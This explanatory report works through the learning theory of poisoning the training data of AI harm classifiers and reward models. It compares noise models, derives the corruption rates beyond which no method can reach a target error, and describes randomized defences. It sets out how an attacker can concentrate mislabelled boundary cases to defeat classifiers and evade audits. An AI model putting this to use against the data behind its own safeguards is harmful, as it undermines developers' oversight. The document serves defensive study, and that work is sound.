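# How much corrupted training data defeats harm classifiers and reward models: learning theory and provable defences

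## Harm classifiers, reward models and their training data

A harm classifier labels requests to an AI system, or the system's outputs, as harmful or harmless. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train language models towards answers that people prefer. Both learn from examples, and developers rarely control every person or program that produces them. Inserting or altering some of these examples, known as data poisoning, can make the trained model err. Since 1985, learning theorists have studied how much error a given amount of corrupted data can cause, though mostly for learners far simpler than today's language models.

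### Harm classifiers

A harm classifier is trained on texts labelled 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on the labelled texts. The fine-tuned model gives each text a probability q of being harmful. Training lowers the sum of the losses on all the examples, where the loss is −log q for a text labelled harmful and −log(1 − q) for one labelled harmless. A mislabelled example has the same weight in this sum as a correctly labelled one.

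The constitutional classifiers of the AI company Anthropic show one source of such pairs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, recipes for mustard are allowed, but recipes for mustard gas are not. A language model without safety training then wrote requests for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model filtered out accidental refusals. The developers multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. For the first prototype, they also had a model invent new attacks. They added harmless texts from outside contractors to keep the classifier from flagging ordinary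 conversation. People therefore wrote the rules and part of the harmless pool, and software produced most of the rest.

To turn the classifier's probability into a decision, the developer picks a threshold, and the system blocks every text that scores above it. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Sharma and colleagues searched for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within fixed limits. One limit allowed an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Their prototype, which put robustness first, refused about 44% of real traffic. An improved version with the same constitution refused about 1.74%,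 and a version that covered only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. With that narrower classifier in place, the success rate of a set of synthetic jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, which works in stages. Its classifiers read the request and the answer together and were trained with one label for the whole exchange. In one design, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes about 10% to a more accurate one, so the first stage can tolerate many false positives. The final version flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

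Developers set thresholds by a limit on false positives, so bad data about harmless texts can cause false negatives. If a classifier cannot recognize harmless chemistry, the developer has to raise the threshold to avoid flagging it, which lets harmful requests through as well. When Sharma and colleagues removed the training examples generated from their list of harmless categories and kept only the general harmless pool, the classifiers caught far fewer jailbreaks at the same false-positive limit. An attacker can also target the texts used to set the threshold, because a developer who calibrates on corrupted conversations will choose the wrong threshold even for a well-trained model.

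### Reward models

A reward model learns from comparisons. Each comparison holds a prompt, two answers and a label that records which answer is better. The standard way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

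P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores matters: adding the same constant to both leaves the probability as it was. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88.

Developers build a reward model by attaching a small linear layer to a language model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single score, r. They then minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons. If the model scores the better answer 2 points higher, the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss when the label is correct and 2.13 when it is reversed. Training on the reversed label reduces the loss by narrowing or reversing the gap between the scores. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train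 a language model to produce answers that score well, so errors in the scores become errors in what it is rewarded for writing.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same comparisons (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*). It replaces the separately learned score with the logarithm of a ratio, the model's probability of writing an answer divided by a fixed reference model's probability of writing it, and keeps the logistic form of the loss.

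### Who supplies the data

Different contributors touch different parts of a record, and this decides what a dishonest or compromised one could do.

| Source | What it usually supplies | What it could corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Contract annotators | Labels; sometimes the harmless texts as well | The label, and the text where the annotator writes it |
| Users | Conversations and votes on answers | The prompt and the vote, but seldom the answers, which a model writes |
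| Red-teamers (people hired or invited to attack a model) | Attempted jailbreaks and reports of success | The input, and the label if the developer takes the report on trust |
| AI-written examples | Requests, answers and labels | Every part, if the generating model or its instructions are corrupt |
| Public datasets | Complete records | Every part, before the developer obtains the data |

Real pipelines mix these sources. The harmless pool for the first constitutional classifiers included datasets other teams had built for preference modelling, so a single corrupted dataset could in principle reach both kinds of model. Anthropic ran a public demonstration in February 2025 partly to gather more data, and 339 participants who got past at least one question held more than 300,000 chats. Reward models are commonly trained on pooled datasets. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human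 Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes a preference model trained on about 700,000 comparisons from at least seven open datasets.

The corruption rate η is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. At η = 0.01, an attacker would control 7,000 comparisons in a pool of 700,000. If fifty annotators label equal shares and one is dishonest, η is 0.02. This measure suits AI-written data less well, because one wrong rule in a constitution can spoil every example that a model generates from it, and η then depends on how many examples that rule produced. The attacker's powers also matter. Yang and colleagues distinguish an attacker who reverses labels in a dataset of fixed size from one who adds new records, and learning theory has separate formal models for several such powers.

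### The elements of learning theory

Suppose a cookery forum gives every post a rudeness score between 0 and 1. Posts that score 0.6 or more are abusive and the others are fine, but the moderators do not know this threshold. They have a sample of labelled posts and want a rule that works on future posts.

This is a simple case of the framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, which Servedio (2025) surveys in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. The *distribution* is how often each kind of input occurs; here, all scores are equally common. The *hypothesis class* is the set of rules the learning algorithm may choose from; here, every rule of the form "flag a post if its score is at least t". The *error* of a rule is the probability that it mislabels a fresh, uncorrupted input from the distribution. A cut-off of 0.7 mislabels the posts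 between 0.6 and 0.7, so its error is 0.1. The *target error* ε is the highest error that the developer will accept.

A single error rate for all inputs can mislead when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything has an error rate of 0.0001 but misses every harmful request. A statement about ε therefore means little without knowing the distribution of inputs, and a developer who cares about missed harms has to measure error on harmful requests separately.

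*Empirical risk minimization* means choosing the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training data. For example, ten posts might have scores of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. With correct labels, any cut-off above 0.55 and up to 0.65 makes no errors, and the midpoint of that range is 0.6. If someone relabels the post at 0.65 as harmless, the cut-offs without errors lie between 0.65 and 0.75 and the midpoint moves to 0.7, so one bad label in ten has produced an error of 0.1. Relabelling the post at 0.95 instead would not change the chosen cut-off, because the original cut-offs would each make one error and all others would make more. Training by gradient descent on the losses above replaces the error count with a smooth substitute, and it may react differently to a bad label.

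On clean data, more examples buy a lower error. Suppose the class has N rules and one of them is perfect. A rule with error above ε agrees with a single random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm). The chance that any bad rule survives all m examples is thus below N·exp(−εm). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ gives the sample size that Servedio states:

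m = (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)).

With 100 possible cut-offs, a target error of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, about 760 posts suffice. The argument requires correct labels and examples drawn from the true distribution. If an attacker controls part of the sample, the right rule may disagree with some of the labels, and a bad rule may match them all.

Most useful classes contain infinitely many rules, and for these the *VC dimension* d replaces ln N. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Cut-off rules have d = 1, because they can label one post either way but can never flag the lower-scoring of two posts and pass the higher-scoring one. Rules that flag every score inside some interval have d = 2, and linear rules over n numerical features have d = n + 1. The number of clean examples needed grows roughly as d/ε. This formula is of little practical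 use for fine-tuned language models, because their d is very large and they often learn well from far fewer examples than the formula gives.

The forum was an easy case because the class contained a perfect rule, which theorists call the *realizable* case. In the *agnostic* case, no rule in the class is perfect, and the learner can only hope to come close to the best one. For example, a rude-sounding post may be a joke between friends, which no cut-off on rudeness will detect. Harm classification in biology has the same difficulty, since makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that people with harmful aims can present dangerous work as ordinary research. Comparisons are agnostic by construction, because the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that honest judges sometimes disagree. If answer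 A truly leads by half a point, the formula predicts that 62% of honest judges will prefer it, so even a perfect scoring rule will disagree with the other 38% of the labels.

### Boundary cases

A boundary case is an input close to the line between harmful and harmless, or a comparison between two answers of similar quality. An example for a classifier is a question about which cleaning products are unsafe to store together, which asks for safety advice but shares vocabulary with requests about toxic gas. An example for comparisons is a pair of accurate summaries of the same article, one a sentence shorter than the other. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that some projects let raters declare a tie in such cases.

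Classifiers do worse on such inputs even when nobody has tampered with the data. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. The team left examples from automated attacks out of these classifiers' training data because the supposedly harmless ones were so close to the forbidden categories that they added noise.

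Developers can respond by moving the line between blocked and allowed requests. When Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, the biology classifier blocked a wide margin of requests that were very likely benign, and blocked requests went to a less capable model. In August 2026 the company rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Narrowing the margin takes training examples that show precisely where the line runs, and these are the examples whose labels are hardest to check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* names targeted examples of this kind as a promising next step.

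### The question in exact form

For a given hypothesis class, target error ε and set of changes the attacker may make to the data, we want to find the smallest corruption rate η at which no learning algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε, however many examples it receives. At that rate, for every algorithm there is a distribution, a correct rule and an attacker controlling a share η of the data that keep the algorithm's error above ε with a probability that more data cannot make negligible.

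How much corrupted training data it takes to defeat a learner depends on the learner's computing time, training method and access to trusted data. A high enough rate of corruption defeats every possible algorithm, even one with unlimited computing time. A lower rate may defeat every algorithm that finishes in a reasonable time, or it may defeat only a developer who trains in the usual way and has no trusted data to check against.

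## Models of corrupted training data

Corrupting 1% of the training data can be almost harmless, or it can make a classifier fail on a whole category of requests. The outcome depends on what the attacker can see and change, and on whether the attacker or chance picks the examples to corrupt. A guarantee proved for one combination of these conditions may not hold for another.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 requests labelled harmful or harmless, of which 200 are boundary cases. The corruption rate η is 1%, so about 100 records are corrupted. How many of those 100 can affect the boundary cases?

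### Errors that fall by chance

Random classification noise, the mildest model, has no attacker. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, describe a reliable process that selects the inputs and a faulty one that labels them. Each label flips independently with probability η, which must be below one half because at one half the labels carry no information. About 100 of the developer's labels flip, and about 2 of those are on boundary cases, which make up 2% of the data.

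Under Massart noise, the label of input x flips with probability η(x), which can vary between inputs but never exceeds a fixed cap below one half. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls a varying flip probability more realistic than a constant one, because human experts find some items harder to label than others. Honest comparisons follow this pattern under the Bradley-Terry model, where labels favour the worse answer more often when the two answers are close in quality.

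For Massart noise, "1% corrupted" could describe the cap on each label's chance of being wrong or the average of those chances. If the cap is 1%, random errors still affect no more than about 2 of the 200 boundary cases. If the average is 1% and the cap is 49%, nearly all the errors can fall on the boundary. About 98 boundary cases would then have wrong labels, with 2 errors among the other 9,800 requests. Each boundary case would still be slightly more likely to have the right label than the wrong one.

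Diochnos also defines malicious classification noise, in which chance selects each example with probability η and an attacker then decides whether to flip its label. The attacker may base that decision on earlier examples. Chance selects about 2 boundary cases, whatever the attacker does. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) recounts that Sloan and Rivest used a similar name, "malicious misclassification noise", in the 1980s for a model equivalent to Massart noise. Malicious classification noise and Massart noise are closely related, because an attacker who leaves some of the selected labels unflipped can produce any flip rate between 0 and η.

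### Attackers who choose which labels to change

Under adversarial label noise, the attacker picks which labels to change, up to a share η of the data, and leaves the inputs unchanged. Nothing limits the flip rate in any one region, so the attacker can use all 100 changes on boundary cases and mislabel half of those cases.

In the agnostic model, the examples come from an arbitrary distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. Servedio explains that if the best rule in the class disagrees with a fraction OPT of the labels, OPT can be treated as a rate of adversarial label noise. Massart noise is a special case of this model, as *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) points out.

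An agnostic attacker fixes the distribution before anyone draws the sample, so the attacker knows how common boundary cases are but not which ones the developer will collect. This attacker still spoils about 100 of the 200 boundary labels by making each one wrong with probability one half. Agnostic learning also measures a rule's accuracy against the corrupted labels, whereas the developer of a harm classifier cares about the correct ones. A classifier that reproduces the attacker's labels at the boundary can therefore score well in agnostic learning and still do badly on the correct labels.

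### Attackers who write the inputs as well

In Huber contamination, each record comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − η and otherwise from a distribution that the attacker chose in advance. The attacker knows the clean distribution but not the sample, and cannot remove clean records. The developer's dataset would hold about 9,900 clean records, including about 198 boundary cases. The attacker can make all 100 bad records mislabelled boundary cases, so about a third of the boundary data would be wrong.

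Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li) gives the attacker unlimited computing power and knowledge of the correct rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state. Each example comes from this attacker with probability η, and the attacker may supply any input with any label. The attacker can react to what has happened so far but cannot foresee later examples. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also defines strong malicious noise, in which the attacker sees the whole clean sample before writing any examples. In both versions the records to overwrite are chosen at random, so only about 2 honest boundary cases disappear. The boundary again ends up with 198 honest records and 100 hostile ones, though an attacker who can watch the data arrive may place the hostile ones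 better.

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) removes this element of chance. The attacker sees the complete clean sample, chooses which examples to remove, and replaces them with any others. The number of replacements follows a binomial distribution, which for the developer's dataset averages 100 and usually lies between 80 and 120. If the dataset contains 200 honest boundary cases, the attacker can replace 100 of them with mislabelled ones, leaving 100 correct records and 100 wrong ones. Under malicious noise, the honest examples would survive, so the attacker could force an even split only in a region about half as common.

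Blanc and colleagues distinguish an attacker's ability to remove examples from its ability to see the sample. In their total variation noise model, the attacker may replace a share η of the clean distribution, but must do so before the sample is drawn. The ability to remove examples can make computationally efficient learning much harder when the distribution of inputs is fixed.

Diochnos instead classes tampering as poisoning if the attacker has a budget and chooses where to use it, and as noise if chance decides where the attacker may tamper and there is no set budget. By that test, nasty noise is closer to poisoning, despite its name.

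### Targeted poisoning

The models so far concern the error rate over all inputs. An attacker may care about only one input, such as a particular request that the classifier ought to block. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, define this attack in five steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of labelled examples.
2. Chance draws a training sample and, separately, one target example from that distribution.
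3. The attacker sees both and changes up to a share η of the sample.
4. The learner trains on the altered sample.
5. The attacker wins if the trained rule gives the target the wrong label.

Ordinary learning theory assumes that the training data and the test input are independent. That assumption fails here because the attacker knows the test input when editing the data. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) notes that the attacker can also make different changes for each target.

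For example, suppose the 10,000 requests cover 500 topics, with 20 requests on each, and the classifier gives every topic its majority label. Changing 11 of a topic's labels flips its majority. An attacker who must commit to one set of 100 changes can make the classifier mislabel 9 topics, or 1.8% of requests. An attacker who knows the target needs only 11 changes, a corruption rate of 0.11%, and can do this for any of the 500 topics. Chornomaz and colleagues use the same idea in their proofs, with coins in place of topics. At the boundary, a targeted attacker can still change only 100 records at a time, but can reach any of the 200.

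The table gives the average result at the boundary when the attacker does as much damage there as the model permits.

| Model | What the attacker sees | What can change | Who picks the examples | Boundary records, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | No attacker | Labels | Chance | 198 / 2 |
| Massart noise, cap 1% | No attacker | Labels | Chance | 198 / 2 |
| Massart noise, average 1%, cap 49% | No attacker | Labels | Chance, at rates that vary by input | 102 / 98 |
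| Malicious classification noise | Examples so far | Labels | Chance | 198 / 2 |
| Adversarial label noise | The dataset, or only its distribution in the agnostic version | Labels | Attacker | 100 / 100 |
| Huber contamination | The clean distribution | Inputs and labels | Chance | 198 / 100 |
| Malicious noise | The distribution and the examples so far | Inputs and labels | Chance | 198 / 100 |
| Nasty noise | The whole clean sample | Inputs and labels | Attacker | 100 / 100 |
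| Targeted poisoning | The whole clean sample and the target | Inputs and labels | Attacker, afresh for each target | 100 / 100 |

### Which model fits which situation

An annotator who errs equally often on every item produces random classification noise, while one who errs more often on hard items produces something closer to Massart noise. Both models assume independent errors, which is often unrealistic. An annotator who misreads a guideline will mislabel most of the items it covers, and the flip rate on those items can exceed one half. Adversarial label noise is then the nearest model, even though the errors are unintentional. Kearns and Li described a similar problem, in which transmission equipment fails repeatedly for a short time and causes bursts of errors. They noted that a model with a stronger attacker, who may alter any fixed share of the sample, covers such cases.

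Malicious classification noise describes a hostile annotator who receives random items. If one annotator in a hundred is hostile and all have equal workloads, that person labels 100 requests, of which about 2 are boundary cases. Random assignment therefore limits how many boundary cases a hostile annotator can mislabel. This protection disappears if annotators can choose their items from the queue, because a hostile one could then take up to 100 boundary cases, as under adversarial label noise. Malicious noise describes a hostile annotator who also writes the texts.

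Users who submit examples can only add data. Huber contamination describes a user who knows roughly what the dataset contains, and malicious noise describes one who can follow its growth and adapt. If users add 101 hostile records to 10,000 honest ones, η is 1% and all 200 honest boundary cases remain. These models fit less well when the developer labels the submissions, because the user then controls the input but not the label, and malicious noise overstates the threat. They also fit less well for votes on answers, where the user controls the label but seldom the answers.

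Nasty noise fits an insider who can edit the finished dataset. Adversarial label noise is enough if the insider can change only the labels, and targeted poisoning is the right model if the insider wants one known request to get through. Nasty noise draws the number of edits from a binomial distribution, while a real insider probably plans a fixed number, but this makes little difference with 10,000 records.

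A biased AI labeller makes the same mistake on every request of a given kind. For example, it may label every question about storing cleaning products as harmful. Its errors are not independent, and in the affected region they are at least as common as correct labels, so both random classification noise and Massart noise are poor models. The agnostic model fits better, but it allows for the most damaging errors possible, and a bias that nobody designed may do much less harm. If the AI also writes the requests, it may leave out some kinds, and total variation noise allows for such gaps.

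These mismatches affect guarantees and impossibility proofs differently. A training method that withstands a strong attacker also withstands any weaker attacker whose every move the strong one could copy, but a proof that no method can withstand the strong attacker may not apply to the weaker one. A developer whose only threat is outside users can therefore rely on a guarantee against nasty noise, while the limits proved for nasty noise may not apply.

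### Why random errors average out

Take a rule whose error on clean data is e, and compare it with labels that flip at random with probability η. The rule disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability e(1 − η), or when the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)η. Adding the two gives

disagreement = η + (1 − 2η)e.

Random noise thus raises the correct rule's disagreement rate from zero to η and multiplies the gaps between rules by 1 − 2η, but it leaves their order unchanged. At η = 1%, the correct rule disagrees with 1% of the labels and a rule with 2% error disagrees with 2.96%. At η = 40%, they disagree with 40% and 40.4%. The gap stays the same size as the dataset grows, while chance fluctuations in the measured rates shrink, so with enough data the rule with the fewest disagreements is almost certainly a good one.

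Diochnos proves how much data is sufficient when the class has N rules, one of which is correct, and the developer accepts a target error ε and a failure probability δ:

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

For 100 rules, a target error of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives about 173,000 examples at η = 1% and 4.1 million at η = 40%. Better bounds exist, so these numbers are higher than necessary. The ratio between them is more useful, and it shows that going from 1% to 40% random noise multiplies the data requirement by 24. The requirement grows without limit as η approaches one half, but it is finite at every rate below that.

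Massart noise also averages out, but more slowly where the flip rate is high. If the rate is 49% at the boundary, the developer expects 102 correct labels and 98 wrong ones there, and the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones by chance more than a third of the time. In a dataset of a million requests with the same proportions, the developer expects 10,200 correct labels and 9,800 wrong ones, and a wrong majority is rare.

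An attacker who chooses the labels can remove this small advantage. The labels at the boundary then split 100 to 100 in a dataset of 10,000 requests and 10,000 to 10,000 in a dataset of a million, because the number of labels the attacker can change grows in proportion to the dataset. The boundary cases could be harmful with half relabelled as harmless, or harmless with half relabelled as harmful. The developer sees the same data either way, so no algorithm can determine which is true, however many examples it has.

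The attacker can do even better by choosing a smaller region. Suppose the hypothesis class contains a rule that is wrong on exactly 150 of the boundary cases, and the attacker flips 100 of those 150 labels. The correct rule then disagrees with 100 labels and the wrong rule with 50. Empirical risk minimization selects the wrong rule, and more data with the same share of corruption makes that outcome more certain.

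Random errors do not always average out. *The Difficulty of Random Attribute Noise* (Goldman and Sloan, 1991) studies random errors in features rather than labels. If every feature flips at the same rate, an algorithm can still learn simple rules that require certain features to occur together, at any rate below one half. But if each feature has its own unknown rate, the noise is nearly as harmful as malicious noise, and no algorithm can tolerate more than a small amount.

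### What a disagreement rate can reveal

Developers often judge a dataset by how many of its labels differ from those of a trained model or a second annotator. This works under random classification noise, because the best rule's disagreement rate is close to the noise rate η. In the attack on 150 boundary cases, however, the chosen rule disagrees with only 0.5% of the labels, yet it has an error of 1.5% on clean data. The correct rule would disagree with 1% of the labels, which is the true corruption rate.

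A careful audit can miss the problem too. If experts relabel 500 requests drawn at random, they will find about 5 wrong labels whether the 100 errors are scattered by chance or concentrated on the boundary. The audit would include about 10 boundary cases, and in a concentrated attack all 5 errors would be among them. A dataset with 10% random errors has ten times the overall error rate of either dataset above, but with enough data a developer could learn a better classifier from it than from the attacked dataset.

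Developers would learn more by auditing the boundary cases separately. Even a high error rate there does not prove an attack, because honest annotators who find those requests nearly impossible to judge could mislabel 98 of them where an attacker would mislabel 100.

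## The corruption rate at which a target error becomes unreachable

An attacker who controls a limited share of the training data can make the wrong label look as well supported as the correct one for only a limited share of requests. That share of requests determines the lowest error that any training method can guarantee. For malicious noise, Kearns and Li proved that a target error of ε becomes unreachable once the corruption rate η reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 1%, the limit is just under 1% of the training data.

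### Two possible truths, one dataset

Suppose that 1% of the requests to an AI system are the same question about mixing cleaning products, always in the same words. The developer's hypothesis class contains one rule that labels this question harmful and another that labels it harmless, and the two rules agree on every other request. The training set has 10,000 honest records and 100 from an attacker, so η is about 0.99%. The proof has five steps:

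1. Honest records are a share 1 − η of the data, and the question is a share p of the honest records. Correctly labelled copies are therefore a share (1 − η)p of the data, which here means 100 records.
2. The attacker submits only copies of the question with the wrong label. They are a share η of the data, or another 100 records.
3. The two labels tie when (1 − η)p = η.
4. If the question is in truth harmful, the honest copies have the label "harmful" and the attacker's copies have the label "harmless". If it is in truth harmless, the two groups swap labels. The developer receives the same data either way.
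5. Any training method therefore produces the same classifier in both cases. That classifier gives the question one label, so in one of the two cases it is wrong on a share p of requests.

Setting p = ε in step 3 and solving for η gives η = ε/(1 + ε). Equivalently, an attacker who controls a share η of the data can force an error of η/(1 − η).

More data does not help a method distinguish the two cases, and choosing between the two rules at random does not solve the problem either. A method that picks the "harmful" rule 70% of the time fails 70% of the time if the question is harmless. Whatever the probability, the method fails at least half the time in one of the two cases. An attacker who controls more than the necessary share of the data can fill the rest with clean records, so the limit also holds at every higher corruption rate.

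Kearns and Li's own proof has separate sources for harmful and harmless examples, which suits harm classifiers. It uses four inputs: one that both rules flag, one that neither flags, and one that each rule flags alone. The attacker corrupts a share η of each source. No method can then guarantee both a miss rate below ε on harmful requests and a false-positive rate below ε on harmless ones. This version remains informative when harmful requests are rare. In Kearns and Li's example, 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% corruption.

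### What empirical risk minimization achieves

Empirical risk minimization, which chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest records, can come arbitrarily close to this limit. In the example, the correct rule disagrees with at most 100 records, all of them the attacker's, so the chosen rule also disagrees with at most 100. Even if all of those are honest, the chosen rule is wrong on only 1% of the 10,000 honest records. In general, if a rule has error e, the honest records it disagrees with make up a share e(1 − η) of the data. For the chosen rule, this share cannot exceed η, so e is at most η/(1 − η), the same error that the attacker can force.

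That count covers only the training sample. To extend it to new requests, the developer needs enough data for every rule in the class to have nearly the same error on the honest records as on fresh inputs. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, quotes a standard bound of this kind in terms of the VC dimension d. It follows that empirical risk minimization needs about

m = dε/Δ², where Δ = ε/(1 + ε) − η,

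ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Δ is the distance between the actual corruption rate and the limit. For a target error of 1%, the formula gives about 420d examples at η = 0.5% and 12,300d at η = 0.9%, compared with roughly 100d for clean data.

Part of this data requirement is unavoidable, because every method needs at least about ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues proved this in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999). At η = 0.9% and large d, the bound is about 1,100d. They also proved that empirical risk minimization needs about dε/Δ² examples close to the limit, and they found methods that need fewer for some simple classes, such as unions of at most d intervals. The conference version, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, adds that for any class with a large enough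 d, there are input distributions on which another method beats empirical risk minimization.

Well below the limit, corruption costs the developer much less. Kearns and Li showed that if η is under ε/4 and the class has N rules, any rule that disagrees with at most a share ε/2 of each source will do, given

m = (24/ε)(ln N + ln(2/δ))

examples from each source, where δ is the accepted probability of failure. With 100 rules, a target error of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, this comes to about 20,000 examples per source. The clean-data formula gave 760. The sample size has grown by a large constant factor, but it still depends on 1/ε rather than on its square.

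### Half the rate for an attacker who edits the data

An attacker who can edit the finished dataset, as in nasty noise, needs to corrupt only about half as many records as one who can only add them. Suppose the dataset has 10,000 honest records, of which 100 are copies of the question. If the attacker changes the labels on 50 of the copies, 50 correct labels and 50 wrong ones remain. Each changed label narrows the gap between the two counts by two, twice as much as an added wrong label would. The labels tie when p = 2η, so the attacker can force an error of 2η, and a target error of 1% becomes unreachable at η = 0.5%.

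Bshouty and colleagues proved that this holds for every non-trivial class. They also proved that any error above 2η is reachable for classes with a finite VC dimension, although the number of examples needed grows as the target approaches 2η. Empirical risk minimization again suffices. After 50 edits, the correct rule disagrees with at most 50 records, and the chosen rule has no more disagreements than the correct one. The chosen rule may therefore be wrong on 50 of the honest records that survive and on the 50 that the attacker replaced, which is 100 of the original 10,000, or 1%.

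The attacker in this example changes only labels, so the same limit applies to adversarial label noise when the developer measures error against the correct labels.

### Classifiers that flip coins

All these limits assume a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same input the same label. A *randomized* classifier decides afresh on each request, flagging the input with some probability. If it flags the cleaning question half the time, it is wrong on half the copies whichever label is correct, so its error is p/2 instead of p.

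Under malicious noise, the error that the attacker can force then drops to η/(2(1 − η)). Setting this equal to ε gives a limit of

η = 2ε/(1 + 2ε),

which is 1.96% for a target error of 1%. Some texts state the malicious limit in this form and others as ε/(1 + ε), because the first applies to randomized classifiers and the second to deterministic ones. Kearns and Li wrote that their results also hold for rules that flip coins, but Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that ε/(1 + ε) does not.

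When one question appears 200 times with its labels split evenly, a learner can easily tell that it should answer with a coin flip. Most requests appear only once, so the learner has to infer which ones are doubtful from the labels of other requests. Blanc recounts that the 1999 work reached the optimal error, which is half the deterministic error, only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. With a sample proportional to d, it reached 6/7 of the deterministic error. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues asked whether a moderate sample could achieve one half, and Blanc proved in 2026 that it can. Blanc's method comes within γ of the optimal error, using a number of examples proportional to d/γ².

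The method requires the classifier to pass a test for every rule in the class, because any of them might be correct. For each rule, the learner counts the training records that disagree with it. If the rule is correct, all of those records are corrupted. The classifier passes if its expected number of mistakes on the remaining records is at most half that count. In the example with 10,100 records, each of the two rules disagrees with 100 records, so the classifier may make at most 50 mistakes on the rest, on average. A classifier that always flags the question fails, because it makes 100 mistakes if the "harmless" rule is correct. A classifier that flips a fair coin makes 50 mistakes on average whichever rule is correct, so it passes both tests.

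To find such a classifier, the learner keeps a weighted mixture of rules. In each round it uses empirical risk minimization on weighted records to find the rule whose test the current classifier fails by the most, then gives that rule more weight. It stops when the classifier passes every test to within a small margin, which takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/γ. With probability 16/19, the finished classifier labels a request by a majority vote of seven rules drawn from the mixture. Otherwise it uses a single rule drawn from the mixture. Blanc proved that picking at random among the class's own rules, without voting, cannot reach the optimal error in general.

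### Randomized classifiers against an editing attacker

Under nasty noise, the same method guarantees an error of 3η/2. The test allows up to half as many mistakes on surviving honest records as there are edits, and the classifier may also be wrong on every record the attacker replaced. Blanc derives the same figure from an earlier result by Blanc and colleagues, which converts a method with error τ under malicious noise into one with error of about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. Setting τ to η/(2(1 − η)) gives 3η/2, and setting it to the deterministic error, η/(1 − η), gives 2η.

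Blanc also proved that no method can achieve an error below 3η/2 if it must work for every distribution of inputs. Suppose 10,000 requests include 100 copies of question A, 100 copies of question B, and 9,800 other requests that appear once each. At η = 1%, an attacker can edit about 100 of them. The attacker turns 99 copies of B into wrongly labelled copies of A and changes the label on the last copy of B.

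The labels on A are now almost tied, so the learner can do no better than guess, which adds 0.5% to its error. Question B now looks like any other request that appears once. The learner cannot tell which of these 9,801 requests has a wrong label, so it does best to trust them all. It therefore gets B wrong, which adds another 1% because B is still common among real requests, for a total of 1.5%. This argument requires a class that can label the rare requests in any combination. The bound weakens by an amount of order 1/d, so the bound is useful only when d is well above 1/η. Fine-tuned language models easily meet that condition.

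A developer who knows how often each request occurs would notice that B had almost vanished from the data. The developer could then distrust B's one remaining label and flip a coin on both questions, which lowers the total error to 1%. Blanc proved that a developer who knows the distribution of inputs can in general achieve an error of η, though possibly only with a very large amount of computation. A clean sample of unlabelled inputs can replace full knowledge of the distribution, but it has to be large, on the order of d/γ⁴ inputs. Logs of real traffic could serve as this sample, provided attackers have not flooded them too.

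Randomized classifiers can also reach an error of η under adversarial label noise. The table shows the lowest error a method can guarantee against each attacker, and the corruption rate at which a 1% target becomes unreachable.

| Attacker | Deterministic: lowest error | Limit for a 1% target | Randomized: lowest error | Limit for a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | 0.99% | η/(2(1 − η)) | 1.96% |
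| Nasty noise, unknown input distribution | 2η | 0.50% | 3η/2 | 0.67% |
| Nasty noise, known distribution or clean unlabelled sample | 2η | 0.50% | η | 1.00% |
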